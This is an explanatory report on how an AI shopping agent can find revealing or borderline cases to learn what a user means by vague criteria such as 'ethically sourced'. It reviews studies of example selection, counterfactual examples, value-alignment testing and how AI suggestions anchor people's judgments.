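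An agent can use FlashProg's procedure more easily, because it requires only verdicts, not proofs. The agent can apply each of its readings to the forty coffees in the shop, list those that get different verdicts, and ask about one of them. It can also use the multiple-choice format. The family farm and the hillside farm from the earlier example together distinguish C, R, P and S, so the agent could describe both farms and ask which of them qualify in one question instead of two.

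But this only works if the user holds one of the four readings. Suppose the user wants a certificate, a clean record and good pay. They would reject the family farm for lacking a certificate and the hillside farm for its low pay, so they would answer "neither". Of the four readings, only S, the seller's own code, rules out both farms, so the agent would wrongly conclude that the user means S. It might then buy coffee from the plantation that is on the seller's list despite credible reports of forced labour.

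Socrates would make the same kind of mistake if the right program were missing from its candidates. The answers cover every candidate, so a user with a different program in mind could still pick an answer, and Socrates would not detect the error. The tests always included the right program, so they could not show how often this would happen. The risk is limited for computer programs because the software can list every program that its language allows and that fits the examples, but no such list exists for the meanings of "ethical".

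As a precaution, the agent can ask another question after it thinks it is finished, about a case where the surviving reading gives a confident verdict. If it has settled on S, it can ask about the plantation, which S accepts but the strict shopper will immediately reject. By the standards of Tiwari and colleagues, this question would be needless if the user did mean S, because S already gives the right verdict. It is still worth asking when the agent can't be sure it has thought of every reading, for the same reason it is worth asking about "30 cm" in a column of inches.

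## How are revealing cases found for an everyday concept, and do they help?

Nobody can list every meaning of "ethically sourced" or "healthy food" the way software can list programs, so an agent needs another way to find revealing cases for such concepts. Some research tools search a large collection for cases that look unclear. Others write new cases by altering ones the user has already judged. Most of these tools are for people building a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, but the problem is the same as the shopping agent's. The classifier applies some reading of a phrase, and its builder wants to see the cases where that reading gives the wrong result.

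### A score near 0.5 is not the same as an unclear case

Many classifiers give each item a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that it belongs to the category. In uncertainty sampling, a method from 1994, a person labels the items whose scores are closest to 0.5. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) describes these items as close to the classifier's current decision boundary, so labeling them helps put the boundary in the right place.

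A case is borderline, by contrast, when people find it unclear, whatever score the classifier gives it. The table shows how the score can fail to reflect people's uncertainty when an agent scores coffees from their listings.

| | The user would find the case clear | The user would find the case unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Score near 0.5 | A co-operative that qualifies under every reading, but whose listing is too short to show it | A farm whose listing explains that its certificate is suspended and under appeal |
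| Score near 0 or 1 | The same co-operative with a full listing | The suspended farm, if its listing still shows the certifier's logo |

*Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect this mismatch in models that handle language and images. First, their scores are often poorly calibrated, so the share of items scored 0.7 that belong to the category may be far from 70%. Such a model can be very confident about an image that people find ambiguous, and unsure about one that they find obvious. Second, a model that follows a written definition writes a verdict and doesn't measure how far an item is from a boundary. In Wang and colleagues' system, the model rates each image from 1 to 5, and the software converts the rating into a yes or a no. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* adds that a biased set of starting examples can distort the scores.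 An agent that has seen only typical coffees could have this problem.

The mismatch shows up in a simulation by Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning*. They had GPT-4o sort business reviews, tweets and voice-assistant commands into categories after reading between 10 and 120 labelled examples. Their measure of success was F1, which combines two others:

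Precision = correct acceptances ÷ everything the classifier accepts

Recall = correct acceptances ÷ everything it should accept

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

False acceptances lower precision, and false rejections lower recall. If an agent and a user each list ten coffees they accept, and seven coffees are on both lists, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.7.

GPT-4o did worse with the examples on which it stated the lowest confidence than with random examples. This was true on all three datasets, however many examples it was given. On business reviews with 120 examples, F1 was 0.29 with the low-confidence examples and 0.74 with random ones. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also trained BERT, a much older language model, and took its confidence directly from its numerical output. For BERT, low-confidence examples did about as well as random ones on two datasets, and better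 on the tweets once there were 100 labels. This suggests that the problem is GPT-4o's stated confidence, but the comparison isn't clean because GPT-4o only read the examples in its prompt, while BERT was retrained on them.

Even a well-calibrated score wouldn't help an agent that has confidently settled on the wrong reading. If the agent applies C, the certificate reading, it will give the uncertified family farm a score near 0, so uncertainty sampling will skip the farm. A search for cases that are unclear under C will find the suspended certificate but will also miss the family farm. To find the farm, the agent needs a second opinion about what the phrase could mean.

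### How Agile Deliberation searches for unclear images

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, began by interviewing five professional content moderators and studying 20 definitions that moderators had written. The moderators relied on ambiguous images to find gaps in their definitions. For example, one definition of "beautiful images" included city parks and excluded industrial sites, but someone then found an industrial site that had been turned into a park, which fit both categories. The moderators found searching for such images slow and frustrating. Similarity search returned pictures that looked alike but weren't ambiguous, and language models suggested search phrases that did not reflect how cropped, blurred or cluttered real photos are.

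Agile Deliberation, which appeared in December 2025, automates much of this search. Its end product is a written definition that a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, uses to classify images. The process has six steps:

1. **Split the concept.** A language model divides the concept into at most three parts and lists kinds of image that might or might not count. For "healthy food", these include fresh fruit, fried fast food, raw ingredients and people cooking. The user looks at sample images and decides which kinds to include.
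2. **Write queries for borderline cases.** The model reads the resulting definition and writes search phrases such as "salads with heavy mayo dressings" and "sweet fruit juice". Each search retrieves roughly 50 to 100 images.
3. **Cluster the images.** The software removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by shared visual features.
4. **Choose a cluster.** The software favours clusters that have been useful so far, but also tries ones that it has rarely shown.
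5. **Pick one kind of ambiguity.** The model writes a sentence about what makes each image in a sample ambiguous. The software then selects a batch of images with similar sentences, so that they all raise the same issue, such as how much creamy sauce a healthy dish can have.
6. **Revise the definition.** The user labels the batch and gives a short reason wherever the label differs from the classifier's verdict. The model drafts several new definitions, and the software keeps the one with the highest F1 on all the images labelled so far. The user can edit it.

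Step 4 uses a standard rule for balancing what has worked against what is untried. The software shows the cluster with the highest value of:

μ + β √(log t / n)

Here μ is the cluster's average usefulness so far, for example the share of the classifier's errors that it helped to correct, t is the current round number, n is how often the user has seen the cluster, and β sets how much weight unfamiliar clusters get. Suppose β is 0.5 in round 8. A cluster of creamy salads that the user has seen four times, with an average usefulness of 0.6, gets a score of 0.96. A cluster of fruit juices seen once, with a usefulness of 0.4, gets 1.12, so the user sees the juices next.

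Step 5 departs from the advice to maximize information. If the user rejects a salad drenched in mayonnaise, the user's verdict on a second one adds little information, and a system that maximized information would move on to another topic. Agile Deliberation shows several salads together because the user may not yet know how much sauce is too much, and comparing them can help the user decide. A shopping agent could do the same with farms whose certificates expired last week, are under appeal or cover only half the crop.

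The second opinion comes from the model in step 2, which can suggest kinds of case that the current definition doesn't mention. Some of these will be distinguishing examples as well as borderline ones. For example, a person who judges food by its ingredients may readily accept the salad with mayonnaise, while a person who counts calories readily rejects it. But the search is unlikely to look for a kind of case that neither the model nor the user thinks of.

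### What nine users achieved with it

Nine people without professional moderation experience each took part in two 90-minute sessions. The two concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play", which covered clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Each person used Agile Deliberation for one concept and searched manually for the other. In the manual sessions, participants used an image search engine and wrote the definition themselves, though they could consult a detailed definition written by a language model. After about 45 minutes of work on a definition, they labelled 200 new images so that Wang and colleagues could compare the classifier's labels with theirs.

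The table compares the classifier's results when it had only the initial description with its results when it used the participant's finished definition.

| Concept and method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 to 0.59 | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0.80 to 0.63 |
| Paid to play, manual search | 0.43 to 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.42 | 0.84 to 0.68 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 to 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.44 | 0.99 to 0.84 |
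| Healthy food, manual search | 0.82 to 0.79 | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.92 to 0.79 |

In every row, precision rose and recall fell, so the finished definitions produced fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. With Agile Deliberation, the "healthy food" classifier went from missing 1% of the images that users would have accepted to missing 16%. The higher F1 is still a real improvement, because two-thirds of what the first classifier accepted was wrong. But a shopper would notice the higher precision and not the lower recall, because shoppers don't see what an agent rejects.

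Part of the improvement didn't require user feedback. After a language model expanded the initial description, F1 in the Agile Deliberation groups reached 0.53 for "paid to play" and 0.50 for "healthy food". This expansion accounted for about half of the total gain for the first concept and a fifth for the second.

The comparison with manual search is weak. Different people used each method on each concept, probably four or five to a group, and they held different views of what the concept covered. The people who searched manually for "healthy food" started at 0.82, so they had much less room to improve than those who started at 0.48. For "paid to play", where the starting points were similar, the gains were 11 points with Agile Deliberation and 8 with manual search, but in groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

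That gap also reversed when Wang and colleagues gave the finished definitions to other models. With the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, the manual definitions of "paid to play" improved F1 by 15 points and the Agile Deliberation ones by 6. With a larger Qwen model, the gains were 12 and 10 points respectively. For "healthy food", the Agile Deliberation definitions still did better with both models.

Above all, the experiment can't show how much the borderline images contributed, because no group saw random or typical images through the same interface. Agile Deliberation also helped people split the concept and used a model to rewrite their definitions, and either could account for the higher scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the system only as a whole. A fairer test would keep steps 1 and 6 but show half the users random images in between.

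There is better evidence that the search saves effort. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the effort needed for good results at 3.1 with Agile Deliberation and 4.7 with manual search, and all nine preferred Agile Deliberation. In the manual sessions, they tried 7.3 searches on average and often stayed with one kind of ambiguity. One person kept looking for healthy food served with fried food. Another said, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions." Agile Deliberation led people to consider more varied problems, such as meals still being prepared and pictures where food wasn't the main subject.

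### Mocha and the grilled cheese sandwich

An agent can also start from a case that the user has already judged and make one small change to it. Researchers call the result a counterfactual example. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2025) describes Mocha, a tool built around this idea.

In their example, a user first defines a sandwich as two slices of bread with meat in between. A grilled cheese doesn't fit this definition, but a language model asked simply whether it is a sandwich would say yes. Because the two answers differ, the case is worth asking the user about. If the user agrees that a grilled cheese is a sandwich, the definition changes from "meat in between" to "any filling in between".

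Grilled cheese is a distinguishing example because it is classified differently under the old and new definitions, so the user's answer will count against one of them. It is also close to a minimal pair with an ordinary ham sandwich, since the two differ mainly in their filling, although only one is grilled. Because they are so alike, the user's answer also indicates which feature made the difference. A vegetable wrap would be a distinguishing example too, but if the user rejected it, the reason could be the missing meat or the missing slices of bread.

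Mocha works with text. In one task, people sorted sentences from business reviews by topic, such as products, service or price. If a user labels "Breakfast was delicious" as being about products, Mocha might infer that any sentence containing a word like "delicious" or "good" is about products. GPT-4o then writes phrases that fit this rule but concern another topic, such as "good but overpriced" for price, and adds one to the original sentence, changing as little else as possible. Mocha looks for near-copies that still match the rule but get a different label from the language model. The user sees them below the original sentence, with unchanged words in grey and new ones in black, and decides on the right label.

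The language model thus provides a second judgment, which an agent applying C lacks. This judgment doesn't have to be right, because the user makes the decision. Suppose the user has approved a certified co-operative. The agent could imagine a similar case in which the co-operative is still certified but inspectors have found children working there. The coffee would still meet C, but a language model would probably classify it as not ethically sourced, so the agent should ask the user.

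Mocha's procedure looks for near-copies that its rule accepts, which can expose false acceptances. In the sandwich example, the rule excludes grilled cheese, which exposes a false rejection. A shopping agent should check for both kinds of error, so it should also remove the certificate from an approved coffee and see whether the language model still classifies the coffee as ethical.

A small change also has to be large enough to alter the verdict. "Breakfast was good but overpriced" is about price, but it still praises the breakfast, so "products" remains a reasonable label and doesn't show an error in the rule. This happened often in the 2024 simulation, which used the same technique. GPT-4o judged that 98% of the near-copies of business reviews had gained the intended new label, but that only 45% had lost the old one. A coffee can't both meet a criterion and fail it, but an agent could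 still make a change that it considers decisive and the user considers trivial.

### What the near-copies added

Eighteen people tried three versions of Mocha for 25 minutes each. The first version showed near-copies that GPT-4o wrote without using the learned rule. The second used the rule, and the third also highlighted the words that had changed.

F1 was higher for 16 of the 18 people when the classifier learned from the near-copies they had labelled as well as from real sentences. The largest drop was for someone whose classifier had already reached 0.92 without the near-copies. Averaged over the individual results, F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.72, precision from 0.63 to 0.87 and recall from 0.47 to 0.64. Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that recall improved less consistently, as one would expect if the near-copies mainly expose false acceptances.

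One participant used near-copies to correct a misconception in Mocha. While sorting sentences from tales by emotion, the participant noticed that Mocha had learned to label a sentence "fearful" if it contained a word like "sister", because the few fearful sentences so far happened to mention sisters. The participant then labelled near-copies that mentioned a sister but expressed other emotions, and Mocha eventually replaced the rule with one based on words like "frighten".

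The classifier trained on near-copies also had more labels, so these F1 figures don't show that near-copies are better than other examples. A fair comparison would give the other classifier the same number of additional real sentences. Comparing the first two versions of Mocha comes closer to testing how examples are selected, because both showed near-copies but only the second built them from the rule. People labelled the near-copies at about the same speed in both versions, and their ratings of the tool's usefulness and of how much they had learned about the data did not differ significantly.

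People completed each group of near-copies faster with the highlighting, and labelled 85 items on average, compared with about 70 in each of the other versions. They also rated the highlighted version as more useful, though not as easier to use or less mentally demanding. An agent that shows a user two similar coffees should therefore point out the difference, because the user may not otherwise notice that the coffees differ in only one way.

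The 2024 simulation provides the most direct comparison between ways of choosing examples. The table gives GPT-4o's F1 on business reviews.

| Labelled examples | Near-copies built from the learned rule | Near-copies built without it | Random examples | Examples with the lowest stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
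| 70 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 120 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

With ten labels on this dataset, near-copies built from the rule worked much better than random examples, but by 70 labels the advantage had disappeared. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest that the near-copies eventually repeat patterns the model has already seen. On the other two datasets, GPT-4o did better with these near-copies than with random examples at every label count, by 0.02 to 0.18, and the advantage did not steadily shrink. A shopping agent will ask a handful of questions at most, so it matters little whether the benefit lasts.

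The near-copies were again added to the original examples, so GPT-4o had more to learn from. But quantity can't be the whole explanation, since near-copies built without the rule did no better than random examples at ten labels and much worse at 120. Filtering the near-copies also helped. When Gebreegziabher and colleagues trained BERT on ten reviews and their near-copies, F1 rose from 0.10 to 0.38 if they first removed near-copies that were garbled, no longer fitted the rule or had failed to change the label.

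The simulation's labels came from the datasets and from GPT-4o, and no person had to judge a near-copy. The simulation shows that near-copies can teach a model a great deal if they are labeled correctly, but not how often a user would label them correctly, which is a large gap for an agent.

### EvalAssist writes borderline cases on request

Users can already get borderline cases on request from at least one available tool. IBM's *EvalAssist* is a web application for having a language model judge texts by a criterion such as "polite" or "biased". The user writes the criterion, tries it on some test cases and revises it before applying it to a large collection. Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues (2025) describe an early version of the tool in which users could record the verdict they expected for each text, and the tool marked where the model's verdict differed.

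*Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that also writes the test cases. The user chooses how many cases should clearly meet the criterion, clearly fail it or be borderline. For the borderline cases, a language model first describes a category that lies between the others. Given a criterion for toxic language, for example, DeepSeek V3 described a category called "Potentially Toxic", which included sarcasm and humour that readers could misinterpret. The model then writes a text to fit the description, which the user doesn't see.

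*Generate, Evaluate, Iterate* (Do, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with an invented engineer, Jane, who wants to detect bias in news articles. She defines a biased text as one "considering only one perspective" and an unbiased text as one that considers several. She asks for a borderline case and gets a short text criticising a government policy. Jane considers it biased, but the tool classifies it as unbiased because it mentions more than one viewpoint. She realizes that a text can mention several views and still favour one, so she changes her definition of bias to "favoring one side, group, or outcome".

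Jane had no doubt about the text, so it wasn't a borderline case for her. It was useful because her judgement of it contradicted her written definition. Asking for borderline cases can therefore be a practical way to get distinguishing ones, even though the tool has no list of rival readings to compare.

Do and colleagues tested the generator with 24 people whose work involved evaluating text. Each person developed one criterion with the generator and another without it. When working without it, they could write their own test cases or choose from ten real ones. Twenty people preferred the generator, mostly because it was fast and produced varied cases. But the criteria developed with and without it matched people's own verdicts about equally well, and people were about equally satisfied with both.

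Participants could generate any mix of cases, so this study, like Agile Deliberation, didn't test borderline cases in particular. Another limitation is that the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, both wrote and judged the test cases. Santillán Cooper and colleagues recommend using different models for the two jobs. An agent that has never considered growers' pay as part of "ethically sourced" is unlikely to write a case that depends on pay, so a second model may find gaps the first one leaves.

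The EvalAssist team interviewed five practitioners who had broader doubts about generated test data. Many doubted that language models could reliably write ambiguous cases, and one described generated data as a "copy of a copy". Revising a criterion after each surprising case can also tailor it too closely to a single example, as Ashktorab and colleagues saw some users do. If Jane had written that criticism of government policy counts as bias, the tool's verdict would have matched hers on that text but been wrong on many others.

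### GATE compares edge cases with plain questions

An agent might not need examples if it could ask good questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in an early experiment with 388 people. In the paper's method, called generative active task elicitation (GATE), GPT-4 questioned each person for up to five minutes and then predicted the person's verdicts on new cases. The three tasks covered which online articles the person would want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses.

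Some participants judged edge cases that GPT-4 wrote, such as whether to accept the email address "user.name+alias@example.co.uk". Others answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an address may contain special characters, or open-ended questions. Another group wrote a paragraph about their preferences without any questions from GPT-4.

Questions from GPT-4 led to better predictions than the written paragraphs did in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs in all three tasks, although the difference for stealing bread wasn't statistically significant. Open questions did particularly well for articles. Edge cases were most useful for email addresses, where only they clearly improved on the predictions GPT-4 made without any information about the person.

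People's descriptions of their own rules help to explain the email result. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted "user@domain.edu". An agent that applied the written rule would have wrongly rejected every university address. People also overestimated how complete their paragraphs were. In the article task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

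The experiment doesn't show that every vague criterion needs edge cases. A person's taste in articles covers many unrelated topics, and one open question about hobbies can reveal several of them. An email rule depends on small details that few people think of until they see an example. "Ethically sourced" seems to resemble both, so an agent could ask an open question about what matters to the user and then test the answer on a coffee where the details conflict.

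### When random examples are good enough

Li and colleagues also ran an exploratory test of three ways to choose articles from an existing pool: at random, to cover varied topics, or by taking those about which a language model was least certain. The methods did not differ significantly, and Li and colleagues cite an earlier study by Margatina and others that also found little difference. This is evidence that the choice of method may matter less than would be expected from the theory of information gain.

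This evidence is limited, though. GPT-4 played the users from short invented biographies, and each run had at most five questions. To save money, Li and colleagues had reduced the pool to a few hundred articles chosen for their variety, so the "random" articles were more diverse than a truly random sample. They measured uncertainty with an older model because GPT-4 didn't provide the necessary probabilities. As the results for GPT-4o's stated confidence show, uncertainty sampling may fail because the uncertainty scores are poor rather than because careful selection doesn't help.

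The task probably also favoured random examples. In the experiments with people, the answers to each test question had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, which implies that two randomly chosen participants would disagree on somewhat more than a third of the questions. If two readings differ on 35% of cases, five random examples have an 88% chance of exposing the difference, so a better method could improve on them only slightly. The chance falls to 10% when the readings differ on 2% of cases.

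Before asking anything, a shopping agent can estimate which of these situations it is in by applying both readings to the shop's stock and counting how often they differ.

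## Should the agent show its own verdicts or ask for the user's first?

Once the agent has picked a revealing coffee, it has to decide how to present it. It could describe the family farm and add, "I would leave this one out", or it could describe the farm and ask whether it counts. The agent can show how it reads the criterion by stating a verdict, and find out how the user reads it by asking for one. A misreading becomes visible only when both have given a verdict on the same case. If the agent says it would leave the farm out and the user scrolls past, the agent still doesn't know what the user thinks.

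### Teaching, learning and checking with 1,000 suppliers

Suppose a bakery's agent has ranked 1,000 flour suppliers by the share of their deliveries that arrive on time, and it counts the top 300 as reliable. If the user and the agent both know that only punctuality matters, they can disagree only about the cut-off.

The agent can show the user its cut-off by saying that it accepts supplier 300 and rejects supplier 301, which also implies its verdicts on the other 998. Finding the user's cut-off from scratch takes longer. There are 1,001 possibilities, including the one where no supplier qualifies, and the agent can halve them by asking about supplier 500, then about supplier 250 or 750, and so on. Ten questions are enough, because they can distinguish up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities.

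If the agent only needs to check whether the user shares its cut-off, it can ask about suppliers 300 and 301 without giving its own verdicts.

| Task | What the agent does | Suppliers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the user the agent's cut-off | Shows its verdicts on 300 and 301 | 2 |
| Learn the user's cut-off | Asks about the middle of the remaining range | about 10 |
| Check whether the cut-offs match | Asks about 300 and 301 | 2 |

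With a million suppliers, learning the cut-off would take 20 questions, but checking the agent's cut-off would still take two. A failed check shows only whether that cut-off is too strict or too lenient, so the agent has to search for the right one.

A real baker would struggle to judge suppliers 300 and 301 usefully, because their records might differ by only one late delivery. Asking about suppliers 250 and 350 is more practical. If the user accepts 250 and rejects 350, the two cut-offs are at most 50 places apart, so the disagreement rate is at most 5%. Learning the user's cut-off that precisely from scratch would take four questions.

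These numbers depend on the assumption that only punctuality matters. Suppose the user also wants flour of consistent quality, and both suppliers in the check happen to provide it. The user will accept 250 and reject 350, as the agent expected, and the agent may buy from a punctual mill whose flour varies from sack to sack.

### Teaching passengers how a car drives

Machine teaching means choosing a small set of examples that will give a learner a particular rule. The learner is usually a program, but Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, applied the idea to people. They wanted passengers to be able to predict what a self-driving car would do in traffic they hadn't seen it handle. Aggressive and cautious cars behave much the same on an empty road, so the software searched for more revealing scenes, such as a merge next to another car.

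To choose the scenes, the software needed a model of how a viewer learns. If θ is a possible objective for the car, meaning the weight it puts on things like speed and distance from other cars, then after several drives the viewer believes:

P(θ | drives) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(driveᵢ | θ)

For a perfect reasoner, P(driveᵢ | θ) is 1 if the drive is the best one under θ and 0 otherwise. That reasoner needed only one example, because a single drive ruled out every wrong objective. Huang and colleagues also modelled less exact viewers, including some who reject an objective only if its best drive looks clearly different from the one they saw.

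They recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched the examples that one of the models had chosen, then picked the car's drive from four options in six new scenes and rated their confidence. People did better with examples chosen for the viewer who compares drives by eye than with the single example chosen for the perfect reasoner (p = 0.025). The number of examples made no difference by itself (r = 0.03).

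But even the best model's examples did not clearly beat scenes chosen at random (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues found that people who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think that it always merged in front, which likely explains the result. They did worse on such scenes than people who had seen neither. When the software always included both manoeuvres, its examples did beat the random ones, though only just (p = 0.049, not corrected for multiple comparisons).

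A purchasing agent could mislead a user in the same way. If it shows only a farm it rejected because of an anonymous complaint, the user may conclude that it rejects every farm with a complaint. It should also show a farm it accepted despite a complaint.

The driving study used a simple simulator and came years before shopping agents built on language models. Later work has extended the approach from what a robot does to what it says. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), a robot described the most informative steps of its plan first. People who had heard a fifth of the plan, about two actions, made predictions with a hit rate of 85%.

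### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) wanted the equivalent of a driving test, a short set of questions that a person could put to any robot to find out whether it shares that person's values. They distinguish this from machine teaching because a tester supplies only the examples and asks for the answers, while a teacher supplies both.

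They describe a robot's values as a weighted sum of features. Each question offers two courses of action, A and B, of which the person prefers A. Φ(A) and Φ(B) are the totals of each feature along the way, and w′ is the robot's set of weights. The robot gives the right answer if:

w′ · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

Many questions are redundant, because a robot that answers some of them correctly must also get the others right. In one example, a robot crossing an island earns 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 point for each ordinary square and 50 for each water square. Two questions are enough. One tests whether the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other tests whether it would rather walk than enter the water. Any robot that passes both will behave as the person wants on that island, provided it acts consistently on its weights and uses the same features as the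 person.

Brown and colleagues also proved a general version of the contrast in the supplier example. A tester needs only two test environments to check a robot if they know their own values, can build the environments, and can see everything the robot would do in them. The number of environments needed to learn an unknown robot's values grows with the logarithm of the number of situations the robot can face.

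People can rarely write down their values as weights, so Brown and colleagues also tried building the test from a person's choices between pairs of simulated drives. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly. One of these had only six questions, though the software had distilled them from 100 answers. In a pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

Those 100 answers might be worthwhile for someone with many robots to test, but not for a shopper with one agent. The agent can avoid the need for them by reversing the roles. Since it can work out its own verdict on any coffee, it can write a short test based on its own reading and have the user take it. However, the proof does not carry over to this test, because nobody can guarantee that a language model and a shopper weigh the same features.

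### The examples people like

Choosing examples by asking users which ones they find helpful can go wrong. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) show why in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*. They studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a program tries to recognise what a person is drawing. Some users saw typical examples of the thing they had been trying to draw, and others saw examples to compare with their own drawing.

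When the program failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw typical examples felt they understood the program better and thought it was more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinion of it, possibly because they sometimes exposed its limitations. To reveal a misreading, an agent needs examples that expose its limitations, so it shouldn't choose them by how much they reassure the user.

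In a later study, *EUCA* (2021), people easily understood typical and similar examples but became confused when similar cases got different predictions, as the two cases in a minimal pair across a boundary do. Participants needed to compare the features side by side, much as Agile Deliberation lets people do with similar images. A short explanation of what makes the predictions differ might also help.

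In *Understanding on the Edge*, Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026) tested such explanations on software. A boundary pair is two similar inputs that a program treats differently. For example, an email address with one dot between two letters is valid, but the same address with two dots in a row isn't. GPT-4.1 explained each of 20 pairs, taken from four small programs, in at most 150 characters. Twenty-seven software professionals rated the explanations for clarity, correctness, completeness and usefulness, without being told that a language model had written them.

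Of the ratings, 63.5% were favourable, 19.5% neutral and 17% unfavourable. One explanation wrongly described the output as changing from three digits to four between the years 199 and 200, when the program had printed four digits both times ("0199" and "0200"). Most people noticed the error, and the explanation's median usefulness rating was 2 out of 5. Participants also asked for more pairs near each boundary, and for explanations that describe the valid case before saying what changes.

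These ratings measure what people thought of the explanations, and nobody tested whether the explanations helped them find a fault. People could also check the explanations by counting the digits on the screen. A user has no similar way to check an agent that says it rejected a farm over an anonymous complaint when the real reason was the missing certificate, and will learn a reading that the agent doesn't apply. The agent should therefore give its verdicts on both farms in a pair, so that the user can compare them with the explanation.

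### How the agent's verdict changes the user's

Showing the agent's verdict first can also change the user's answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination in New York during the pandemic. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Groups without suggestions chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. Groups that saw GPT-4's labels chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them. The effect was just as strong when the screen said the suggestions came from AI.

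Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against people's labels. Its F1 was 0.47 against labels from people working unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both cases. An agent that shows its verdicts before asking for the user's could likewise report a falling disagreement rate without having changed how it reads the criterion.

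Some of the shift may have been an improvement, since the suggestions could have reminded people of labels they had overlooked. The participants were also applying somebody else's categories, whereas a shopper presumably knows more about their own wishes. But a shopper who has never thought about suspended certificates may be just as open to suggestion.

Numbers are vulnerable too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' independent estimates with those they made after seeing an AI system's advice. The weight of the advice is:

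(final estimate − own estimate) ÷ (advice − own estimate)

It averaged 0.51, so the experts moved about halfway towards the advice, whether it improved their estimate or made it worse. If a baker would have said that 85% of deliveries should be on time, but the agent first suggested 95%, the same reaction would lead the baker to settle on about 90%. The agent would then have a cut-off that neither of them started with.

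Seeing a verdict can also stop people from admitting that they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using film questions that the AI system nearly always got wrong. In the last experiment, people without advice declined to answer 35% of the time, but when the AI's answer appeared automatically, they declined 1% of the time. When people were paid for right answers and charged for wrong ones, those shown the AI's answer still declined only 7% of the time, compared with 39% for those without advice. In an earlier experiment, access to advice raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

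"I'm not sure" is a useful answer for the farm with the suspended certificate, because it shows the agent that the case is borderline. A user who sees the agent's "no" first may not give that answer.

Reviewing verdicts is also a poor way to catch misreadings of a criterion. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted. A misreading is an error of the second kind, though users should find their own criterion easier to apply than unfamiliar accounting rules.

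### Does judging first help?

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tests this question most directly. In the study, 240 trainee teachers in China (218 in the main analysis) read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half of the 12 recommendations contained a plausible mistake.

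When the recommendation was misleading, people who had judged first had 1.91 times the other group's odds of a correct final answer. If 30% of the other group's answers were correct, for example, about 45% of theirs would be. Those who judged first were also much less likely to copy the bad recommendation in full (odds ratio 0.40). When the recommendation was good, they did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance. Yan cautions that writing down an answer may have helped in itself, regardless of when people did it.

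A known drawback of judging first is that people become attached to their answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI's advice conflicted with their own judgement, people adopted it in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, this reluctance to switch made them less accurate overall.

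In medicine, seeing the AI's opinion first may even be better. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, found overall scores of 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second, a difference that could be due to chance. But clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

These results matter less for a vague criterion than they seem to. A diagnosis is right or wrong whatever the doctor believes, so a doctor who ignores a better judge makes more mistakes. But the agent is not a better judge than the user of what the user means by "ethically sourced", and a user who sticks to their own verdict gives the agent the information it asked for. The agent may well know more about the facts, such as whether a certificate has expired, so it should give the user the facts before asking and withhold only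 its verdict.

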